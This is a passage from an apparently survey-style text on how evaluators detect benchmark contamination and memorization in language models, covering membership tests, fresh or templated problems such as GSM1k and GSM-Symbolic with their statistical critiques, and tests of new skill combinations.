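If a model assigns the published order of a file a higher probability than each of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. If the model has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so this happens 1% of the time. The evaluator therefore knows the false-alarm rate without a reference model or unseen texts.

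However, the test detects only models that were trained on many items in their published order. If the developer's software shuffled the questions, or the model saw them separately or in paraphrase, the published order is no more probable than any other. The test can also wrongly flag a model when the order isn't arbitrary, because a model may assign a higher probability to a file that runs from easy questions to hard ones than to a shuffled version, even if it has never seen the file. When a benchmark has no natural order, a small p-value is good evidence that the model has seen it, but a large p-value doesn't rule that out.

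### Completing an item, and the case of SWE-bench Verified

An evaluator can also show the model part of an item and ask for the rest, or give it only the benchmark's name and ask for questions. A long exact match is unlikely to be luck. If a model had an even chance of guessing each token, it would get 40 in a row right about once in a trillion attempts. But a model that can't complete an item may still have trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training examples that LiRA had ranked among its top 1,000, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

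OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and describes how models' answers revealed exposure to it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on problems that users reported in public Python projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it.

One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests require a detail that the task never mentions, such as a function with a particular name. A model that doesn't know the original fix has little chance of passing these tests, so passing suggests that the model has seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter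 called "edit_only", which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

The other reason was evidence that models had trained on the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that one fix had added. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the right line numbers from just a task's identifier.

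The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker than some of the others. The comment and several lines of code it quoted were in the project until the fix deleted them, so the model could have learned them from an old copy without seeing the fix or the benchmark. GPT-5 also knew the solutions and might have given them away, although OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had seen, so nobody can calculate how many points of a score came from exposure.

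The evidence still shows that success on some of these tasks doesn't demonstrate skill at solving new ones. Whether a model learned a fix from the benchmark or from a later version of the project, it had already been trained on the solution.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An evaluator should check for faulty tests before blaming a failure on unfamiliarity.

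### Rewritten benchmarks and in-context examples

ConStat (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) is a method for detecting the effect of exposure on performance. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes this kind of method as testing whether prior exposure explains an unusually strong result better than real generalization does. One way to do this is to compare the model's scores on the original benchmark and a rewritten version. Rewriting can change the difficulty, so the evaluator also needs scores from comparable models on both versions. Suppose the suspect model scores 80% on the original and 65% on the rewritten version, while comparable models score 66% and 63%. The suspect model lost 15 points and the others lost 3, so about 12 points of its original score may depend on the original wording.

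This method needs only the models' answers, and it estimates how inflated the score is. But the comparison can hide the suspect model's advantage if the other models have seen the benchmark too. A small gap also doesn't show that the problems were novel, because a model that has learned a solution well enough to recognize a reworded problem will do equally well on both versions.

CoDeC, the method that Zawalski and colleagues introduced, uses the effect of examples in the prompt. For each item x, the evaluator calculates

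Δ(x) = (average log-probability of x after another item from the benchmark) − (average log-probability of x alone).

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. An example usually helps a model that has not trained on the dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary. It adds little if the model has already trained on the dataset, and may disturb a memorized sequence.

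On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, against 89.6% for zlib, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for loss. These figures are for whole datasets, which are easier to classify than single items. The comparison also shares the weakness of the early studies, because the unseen datasets were published after the models' cutoffs. A fine-tuning experiment is more convincing because it kept the dataset the same. Fine-tuning four models on various datasets raised CoDeC's scores above 90% every time.

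The method is much less precise than the AUC suggests. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to four parts of the Pile, and it flagged both the held-out and the training portions for all four Pythia models they tried. Zawalski and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on MMLU produced high scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen. This is a failure for a membership test, but it is useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a kind of question is familiar, because practice on very similar questions also counts as familiarity. However, CoDeC can't distinguish familiarity with a benchmark's style from familiarity with the ideas its hardest questions require. Zawalski and colleagues advise treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing lower scores across models, since some unseen datasets score as high as 60%.

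Zarzecki and colleagues compared CoDeC with two methods that combine weak signals from many items. Across 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The better of the two combining methods, LLM Dataset Inference, was right in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile, where it could compare each portion with a properly matched set of unseen texts. It wrongly reported that all three OLMo 2 models tested had trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, possibly because those portions differ from the test portions in style or difficulty. A positive result is a reason to ask the developer questions, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

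### Why membership is the wrong quantity

Even a perfect membership test would not show whether a problem was familiar. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on semantic duplicates of half of a set of murder mysteries, scores rose by about the same amount on both halves. A membership test would correctly classify every story as unseen, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the score measured performance on novel material.

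A model may also have seen an item once, early in training, and retained nothing that affects its answer. Shihab and colleagues point out that if seen and unseen items produce the same distribution of outputs, no test can separate them, however many items the evaluator collects. But an item that left no trace didn't help the model either, so failing to detect it doesn't change how a score should be interpreted.

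These tests handle paraphrases of training text poorly. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with words of similar meaning. A loss threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts as training data flagged only 2.3% to 2.5% of the altered ones. The test was thus less likely to flag near copies of the training data than texts the model had never seen, perhaps because the substitutions made the wording slightly odd. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also lists paraphrases as a weakness of Min-K% and its successor.

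### Likelihood and internal signals as measures of familiarity

An evaluator could use likelihood as a direct measure of familiarity, without trying to determine whether an example was in the training corpus. Godbole and Jia (2022) did something close to this in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*. They used GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each example in a dataset, then trained other models on the more probable examples and tested them on the less probable ones. On SPIDER, where models turn questions into database queries, T5-base got 78.6% right with a random split and 66.0% with the likelihood split.

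Some of that drop comes from length, because longer questions have lower total probabilities. When Godbole and Jia split the examples within groups of similar length, accuracy was 71.3%, so length explains about 5 of the 12.6 points. The rest may reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty, since the improbable examples also included more complex sentences and queries. The models are old, but these causes are still hard to separate.

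A more basic weakness is that likelihood measures how familiar the wording is. An original problem written in standard textbook phrases can have a high probability, while the familiar Gaussian integral retold as a story about pirates would have a low one. Likelihoods are also hard to compare between models because, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes, their calibration can change with tokenization and model family.

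Signals inside the network might get closer to what the model does with a problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of components, or "concepts". Unfamiliar input should activate more unusual concepts and be harder to rebuild. The energy score combines the two:

F(x) = |x − x̂|² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

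Here x is the model's activity at one token, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and s is a typical reconstruction error. zᵢ is the strength of concept i, and pᵢ is how often that concept was active in the autoencoder's training data. A concept active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

In the small model trained on stories without typos, mean energy rose from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half of the words had a typo. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for training data, so the method can't cleanly classify individual texts. The energy score's correlation with two older measures of unusual input was below 0.09 in absolute value. The researchers interpret this as evidence that their score adds something new, and using it did yield better examples for fine-tuning. But the low correlation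 also suggests that the measures don't all capture the same kind of novelty.

The score also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Even with access, the evaluator would measure novelty relative to the autoencoder's training data, which may differ from the model's. Typos are also a superficial kind of novelty, so a badly typed request for the Gaussian integral could score as unfamiliar even though the model knows the derivation. Before anyone uses the energy score to decide whether a mathematical idea is new to a model, someone should test it on problems whose solutions are known to be present in or absent from the training data.

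### Practice from reinforcement learning

Methods that look for familiar text are least suited to detecting problems a model saw during reinforcement learning. Pretraining lowers the loss on a text, but reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more probable. A model could practise fixing a bug a thousand times without being trained to predict the bug report or the published fix, so its loss on both might look ordinary.

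There is little direct evidence on this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, mentions work on detecting contamination after reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the optimization erases the usual likelihood signals. Tests can fail even on ordinary fine-tuning data. In Zarzecki and colleagues' study, the LLM Dataset Inference test failed to detect the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, in any of the seven medical models they examined.

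Comparing scores is more promising than examining probabilities, because practice should improve a model's scores however the model acquired it. But practice on a kind of task also helps with rewritten versions of that task, so the evaluator needs a control benchmark that requires the same ability in a form the developer is unlikely to have trained for. A model that does very well at repairing Python projects but much worse at equally difficult repairs in an unusual setting may have had a lot of practice with Python projects.

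### What developers disclose

Developers could answer many of these questions by publishing their training data, but few do. Some publish the results of their own searches for test items. OpenAI, for example, searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words shared with test items, and GPT-4's for shared runs of 50 characters. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) gathered developers' results and outside evidence in a database of 566 entries on 91 datasets.

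Sainz and colleagues list 24 contaminated test sets for GPT-3, 16 for GPT-4 and one for Claude 3 Opus. These counts don't show which model had seen the most test data, because a developer that publishes a detailed contamination check gives outsiders more to report than one that publishes nothing.

Developers also commonly state a knowledge cutoff. A benchmark written after that date can't have leaked word for word, though older equivalents of its problems may exist. An evaluator needs to know which stages of training the date covers, since a cutoff for web text may not apply to practice tasks the developer bought later.

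Knowing what kinds of tasks a model was trained on can be more useful than knowing its training cutoff date. NVIDIA, for example, disclosed that it imitated public benchmarks, and an item-by-item membership test would miss that kind of practice. Evaluators who can question a developer should ask which benchmarks it imitated, what tasks it used in reinforcement learning, and whether it filtered for equivalent problems as well as matching text.

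## Writing fresh problems of a familiar kind

An evaluator who doesn't know which problems a model has seen can test it on problems it can't have seen. These can be problems published after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as new competition papers, or private problems that people write to resemble those in an old benchmark. The evaluator can also turn old problems into templates and fill in new numbers, names or puzzle layouts. The model probably knows all these kinds of problem well, so the tests can reveal memorized answers but don't measure ability on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

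### What a drop measures

Suppose a model can work out a share s of a benchmark's problems, and has memorized the answers to a share m of the rest. Its accuracy on the old items is

s + (1 − s)·m,

and its accuracy on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty is s. The drop from old to fresh is therefore (1 − s)·m. If a model scores 90% on old items and 86% on fresh ones, m is 0.04/0.14, or 29%. The model recalled more than a quarter of the answers that it could not have worked out.

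The same amount of memorization causes a smaller drop in a stronger model. With m at 29%, a model that can work out half of the problems would lose 14 points on fresh items, while one that can work out 98% would lose only 0.6. A model whose score doesn't drop may therefore still have seen the old items in training.

It also doesn't show how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of problem. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with murder mysteries, for example, a comparison of the two halves would have shown no drop, because practice on one half had raised both scores. A model that has practised thousands of base-nine sums should do as well on new ones as on old ones, but it might still fail in base eleven. Testing for that failure requires problems with altered rules.

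### When a gap is noise

For an accuracy of p₁ on n₁ old items and p₂ on n₂ fresh ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂).

With 500 old items at 90% and 500 fresh ones at 86%, this is

√(0.90·0.10/500 + 0.86·0.14/500) = 0.0205,

or about 2.1 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is 1.95 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would arise by chance about one time in 20 even if the model were equally good at both sets. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 8 points, so the result is compatible with no memorization and with a lot of it.

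A test of this size would also miss a real gap of 4 points about half the time. To detect that gap 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,030 items of each kind. An evaluator who tests 20 models, none of which has memorized anything, should still expect one false alarm on average.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If 50 items come from one template, or the model answers each item four times, the results within a group tend to agree, and the formula gives a standard error that is too small. If each fresh item is a rewritten old one, comparing each item with its original can detect a smaller gap than the formula implies.

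### Problems dated after the cutoff

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collects 511 programming problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces between May 2023 and May 2024. Each problem is labeled with its contest date, so an evaluator can test a model on only the problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

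On LeetCode problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model fell sharply for contests after August 2023, GPT-4o's for contests after October 2023, and that of Codestral, a coding model, for contests after January 2024. Memorization is a more likely explanation than harder problems, which should have lowered all three models' scores at the same time. DeepSeek's drop also matched its release date, and GPT-4o's matched its stated training cutoff. The monthly scores are noisy, however, because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points for a model that solves half of them.

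These models are now obsolete, but the method still works, and it can also be used to check a model's stated training cutoff. If the model trained on problems from after that date, it has already seen some of the "fresh" ones, and the drop in performance will be too small or absent. A drop that begins several months after the stated cutoff suggests that the date is wrong. Evaluators also have to turn off web search, because otherwise a model can look up a contest's solutions whatever its cutoff.

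In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) did the same with mathematics competitions, testing models within hours or days of each event. To look for memorization, they compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 problems a year. They used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if the score that put a student in the top 1% was five points higher in 2024, a model scoring five points higher that year would not suggest memorization.

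Many models beat this adjusted expectation on AIME 2024 by 10 to 20 points, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, beat it by about 40. With only 30 problems a year, the standard error of the difference for one model can be about 11 points, so luck could explain many of the individual results but is unlikely to explain the 40-point one. That many models exceeded the expectation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 60 problems, and a few 2024 problems that happened to suit models better than students would have raised every score. The stronger evidence is that the excess was much smaller on HMMT, a harder but less famous competition whose old problems are less likely to be in training data.

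The highest scores on the 2025 competitions came from models released too late for a time split to rule out training on the problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four competitions and scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of students. It came out in August 2025, after all four, though it may not have trained on the problems, since a model's training data usually end months before its release. Scores this high also leave little room for a drop. Balunovic and colleagues expected such competitions to become too easy for the best models, possibly as early as 2026.

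### New problems with older equivalents

In 2025 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that problems from that year's AIME resembled questions already on the internet. Balunovic and colleagues confirmed this by searching with OpenAI's Deep Research tool. They list 8 of the 30 AIME problems as having similar versions online, including two that Papailiopoulos had found. They found only one such problem among the 30 from HMMT 2025.

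One of the eight is the first problem of the exam, which asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. A question on Quora, a question-and-answer website, asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Because

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves 21 and 49, which add up to 70. A model that had learned to answer the Quora question would only have to translate the notation, so the older question is a semantic duplicate for any model that can do that.

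Balunovic and colleagues say that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models. A model that solved 27 of the 30 problems, including all eight of these, would drop only from 90% to 86% if the eight were left out, because it solved 19 of the other 22. A model that solved 15, including all eight, would drop from 50% to 32%. Even that exaggerates the effect of the older pages, because the model would probably have solved some of these easy problems without them. The case shows that a date alone can't guarantee that a problem is new, so the evaluator should search for older equivalents before using it.

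A test with a known date also stops being fresh as new models come out. *USA* (2026), a September 2026 paper on training language agents, still uses AIME 2025, whose two versions students took on February 6 and 12, 2025. It notes that the exam can guard against leaks only for models whose training data end before then. It also uses the HMMT problems from February 2026, which extend that protection to models whose training data end up to about a year later.

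### Privately written look-alikes

A private imitation of a public benchmark can test a model regardless of its training cutoff. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to imitate the GSM8K word problems. The researchers commissioned the problems from people who worked without language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the sizes match.

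The researchers checked in several ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier, which would make the test understate memorization a little. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, both trained before GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets, though models that weak probably solve too few problems for the comparison to be informative.

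Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. With 1,319 old test problems and 1,205 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points for a model scoring near 80%, so chance could explain a 2-point drop but is very unlikely to explain an 8-point one. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more (rank correlation about 0.6), which supports memorization as the cause.

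Even the models with large drops had not merely memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models are good enough to solve the problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. In the formula (1 − s)·m, the drop likewise shrinks as s approaches 1, even if m stays the same.

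Keeping such a test private is difficult. To test a closed model, the researchers had to send the problems to its developer's servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so it doesn't protect against contamination in models trained since. Current models also solve grade-school arithmetic so easily that a comparison would reveal very little.

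### New numbers in old problems

Generating problems from templates is cheaper than commissioning them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that add to the calculation, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but should not change the answer. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

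| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than they had on the original problems. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results to support the hypothesis that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

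The added clauses can't show this, because they make the problems harder. In one template, the price of a phone call falls after 10 minutes. The longer version adds another price after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. A student who had never seen any of these questions would also make more mistakes on the longer version.

New numbers can also change a problem's difficulty. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined a template based on a question about a child's 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original question. They estimated from separate addition tests that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. Its actual drop over all templates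 was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated loss was only 0.8 points.

One template can't show how much larger numbers matter overall. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The model's score fell by 8 points, so arithmetic errors probably explain only part of its drop.

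### Whether the drop was statistically significant

Each model's original score is based on only 100 questions, so its standard error is about 3 points for a model near 90% and 5 points for one near 50%. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. When they tested seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline, with a p-value of 0.047 using the largest model in each family and 0.078 using the smallest.

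Two of the four significant differences may be errors in the published results. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions as their fine-tuned counterparts, although their scores on the original questions differ. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the numbers into the wrong row.

However, this analysis treats the old and new questions as unrelated samples, although both come from the same 100 problems, and this makes real differences harder to detect. An alternative is to treat the original questions as one more set like the 50 generated ones. Gemma2-9b-it averages 79.1% on the 50 generated sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so its original score of 87% is 2.6 standard deviations above the average and unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o's original score is almost equal to its average.

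Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 open models and took the shared templates into account. They fitted the formula

log-odds of a correct answer = uₜ + β·v + c·g,

where uₜ is how easy template t is for the model, v is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and g measures the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms. A negative β means that the model does worse on new versions than the numbers alone would predict.

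The numbers across the whole dataset were larger than in the original questions. Without the term for number size, 8 of the 20 models had a significant change. Adding the term removed the significance for four of those eight. Rewording the worked examples in the prompt also removed the effect for five of the eight, in all four formats the researchers tried. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

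Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should almost always solve it again after the names are changed, so ordinary random variation is itself a sign of weak reasoning. This is a reasonable complaint about reliability, but it doesn't help to identify memorization, because a model that has never seen a problem can also make occasional mistakes.

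A narrower version of the original result survives. Some small models from 2023 and 2024 did worse when the numbers changed, and chance and larger numbers don't fully explain the drop. Eight of the 20 results were significant, whereas chance would produce one. But Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and even in 2024, GPT-4o did equally well with old and new numbers.

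### Irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop with irrelevant clauses was statistically significant for all 25 models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Researchers dispute what such mistakes mean. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on GPT-4o from the original study. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were never published, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. These lowered the models' scores about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added clauses it judged truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark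 that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and not significant.

This is good evidence that many "irrelevant" clauses were ambiguous, and that a model may act on one because people rarely mention a fact for no reason. But a language model misled by a clause may also call it ambiguous, so GPT-5.5 may have filtered out the very clauses that mislead models. This is less of a worry because the drop was still not significant when another auditor, Opus 4.6, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. With 117 questions, the test could easily miss a drop of 3 points, but not one of 30.

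Some of the original mistakes were not reasonable readings of the question. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, for example, and in another question o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because the text mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. An evaluator who wants to use such clauses should first have people answer the questions, and keep only the questions whose answers people agree on.

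### Puzzles from a generator

A program can also generate puzzles without starting from an old benchmark. For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote generators for 44 tasks, from sorting and averaging to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. They report that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, far too many to memorize. A solving program checks every puzzle and accepts any correct solution if there are several.

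GPT-5 did best of the 101 models tested, scoring 97.3% on the easy tasks, 81.7% on the medium ones and 71.7% on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy fell by about 17% when it could not run code or use other tools. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores don't show what the best models can do now.

BeyondBench can't measure how much memorization raised any score, because it has no matched set of old items. Srivastava and colleagues note that models with over 90% on GSM8K score much lower on BeyondBench's puzzles, and conclude that older benchmarks overstate reasoning ability. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because Sudoku is not a fresh version of a word problem.

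A sudden fall in accuracy on larger puzzles also doesn't show that a model was relying on memory. The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is the same for any number of disks, but moving a stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time.

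The number of possible instances is also weak evidence of novelty. Renaming the pegs changes a puzzle's text, but the same procedure solves it. Srivastava and colleagues say that they guard only against memorizing exact instances, and that they want to measure whether a model has learned a general method from similar puzzles. That is a sensible aim for a test of whether a model can carry out a known procedure, but every puzzle in such a test is familiar to a model that has learned the procedure.

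Publishing the generator also makes it easier to train a model for the test. The researchers used the same random seed, 42, in all their experiments, so anyone with the code and settings could recreate the test puzzles and train a model on them. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a new seed and keeping it secret, but a developer could still generate a million other puzzles of each type to train on.

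## Testing new combinations of familiar skills

Puzzles from a generator remain familiar to a model that has learned how to solve them. An evaluator can make a test less familiar by combining procedures the model already knows in a new way. For example, the evaluator could encode "twenty-seven" and "sixty-two" by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet, then ask the model to decode the two numbers, add them and write the sum in Roman numerals. The answer is LXXXIX, or 89. Many web pages explain each of these steps, but probably few contain all three.

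To interpret the result, the evaluator has to know whether the combination is new and what score to expect from a model that has mastered each skill separately.

### How likely a combination is to be new

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests combinations of writing skills. A program randomly draws a topic and k skills from a list, and the model must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills. The skills, such as metaphor and the red herring (an irrelevant distraction), all appear in Wikipedia. The text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model can't give each skill its own sentence. In a text about duelling, GPT-4 showed the skill of everyday physics by calling victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

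The argument for novelty starts from the number of possible combinations. The number of ways to choose 4 skills from 1,000 is

(1000 · 999 · 998 · 997) / (4 · 3 · 2 · 1) ≈ 41 billion,

and for 5 skills it is about 8 trillion. It is tempting to conclude that most combinations can't have appeared in any training corpus. But one text can contain many combinations. A text that shows 10 skills contains 210 different sets of four. The count therefore proves little without an estimate of how often each skill occurs.

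Yu and colleagues made such an estimate for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of short texts that show a particular set of k skills on a particular topic is

pₛᵏ · pₜ · L,

where pₛ is the average share of texts that show a given skill, pₜ is the same for a topic, and L is the number of sentences in the corpus. After removing 17 common skills, they put these at no more than 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion. The table compares the result with how often GPT-4 got full marks in the strictest version of the test.

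| Skills combined | Expected occurrences of each combination | GPT-4, full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With four skills, the corpus could contain every combination about five times, so GPT-4's score of 48% is no evidence that it can handle new combinations. With five skills, GPT-4 scored 12%, and at most 7% of combinations would appear in the corpus. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, more than 40% of its correct answers would use new combinations. However, the 12% counts the best of three attempts and covers only the combinations without common skills, probably about 40 of the original 100, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. With six skills, almost none of the combinations should appear in the corpus, so nearly every success should be on a new combination, but GPT-4's score of 8% probably amounts to only about three successes.

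Training corpora have also grown, so a test that guaranteed novelty in 2023 may no longer do so. If the same rates held in DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, each five-skill combination would occur about 1.8 times and each six-skill combination about 0.03 times.

The weakest assumption is independence, because real texts don't combine skills at random. A political speech may contain several rhetorical devices, while a parts catalogue may contain none. Suppose the skills occur in only half of all texts but are twice as common there. Each skill's overall frequency stays the same, but a set of k skills becomes 2ᵏ⁻¹ times as common. Each five-skill combination would then occur about once, and recall could explain all of GPT-4's successes. Each six-skill combination would occur about 0.03 times, so recall still couldn't explain most of the successes.

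Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they checked independence only for pairs of skills. In this example, pairs would be twice as common as expected, which a careful check should reveal. But skills can be independent in pairs and still cluster in larger groups. If the corpus is open, searching it for a random sample of the combinations is safer.

Practice can also make the task itself familiar. Yu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that fine-tuning on examples of such texts raised scores somewhat, so they published only a tenth of their skills and topics. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) examines the effect of practice by fine-tuning models on texts that combine up to three skills, then testing them on texts that combine four and five, and separately on skills kept out of the fine-tuning.

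### What score to expect from the parts

Suppose a task has four steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes the whole task 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. A score of 81% is therefore no sign of trouble with combining the steps. Only a score below the prediction shows a composition gap:

gap = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ − accuracy on the combined task.

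Errors on different steps are not always independent. A model that gets each of four steps right 95% of the time would solve 95% of the problems if it failed every step on the same 5%, and 80% if every error fell on a different problem. A score below 80% therefore means that the model does worse on the steps together than separately, whatever the pattern of its errors. The range of possible scores is much wider when the steps are less reliable. With four steps at 75% each, independent errors would give a score of 32%, but anything from 0 to 75% is possible.

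The evaluator should also measure each step on the kind of input it will receive in the combined task. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces 25 functions that change strings of letters. One of them puts marks around every character, turning "abc" into "«a»«b»«c»", so the next function in the chain receives nine characters instead of three. A model could make more mistakes on the longer string even if it understands how to chain functions.

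Sometimes the gap is too large for such details to matter. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on single functions, and it then applied about 90% of them correctly. At that rate, it should get two in a row right about 81% of the time, but it managed less than 25%. On chains of three, its most common failure was to ignore the chain, for example by analysing only one function.

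### OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, applied the idea to mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators, covering areas from arithmetic to geometry, and used them to produce matched training and test sets so that they could control what a model practised before the test. They based three kinds of test on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's types of creativity.

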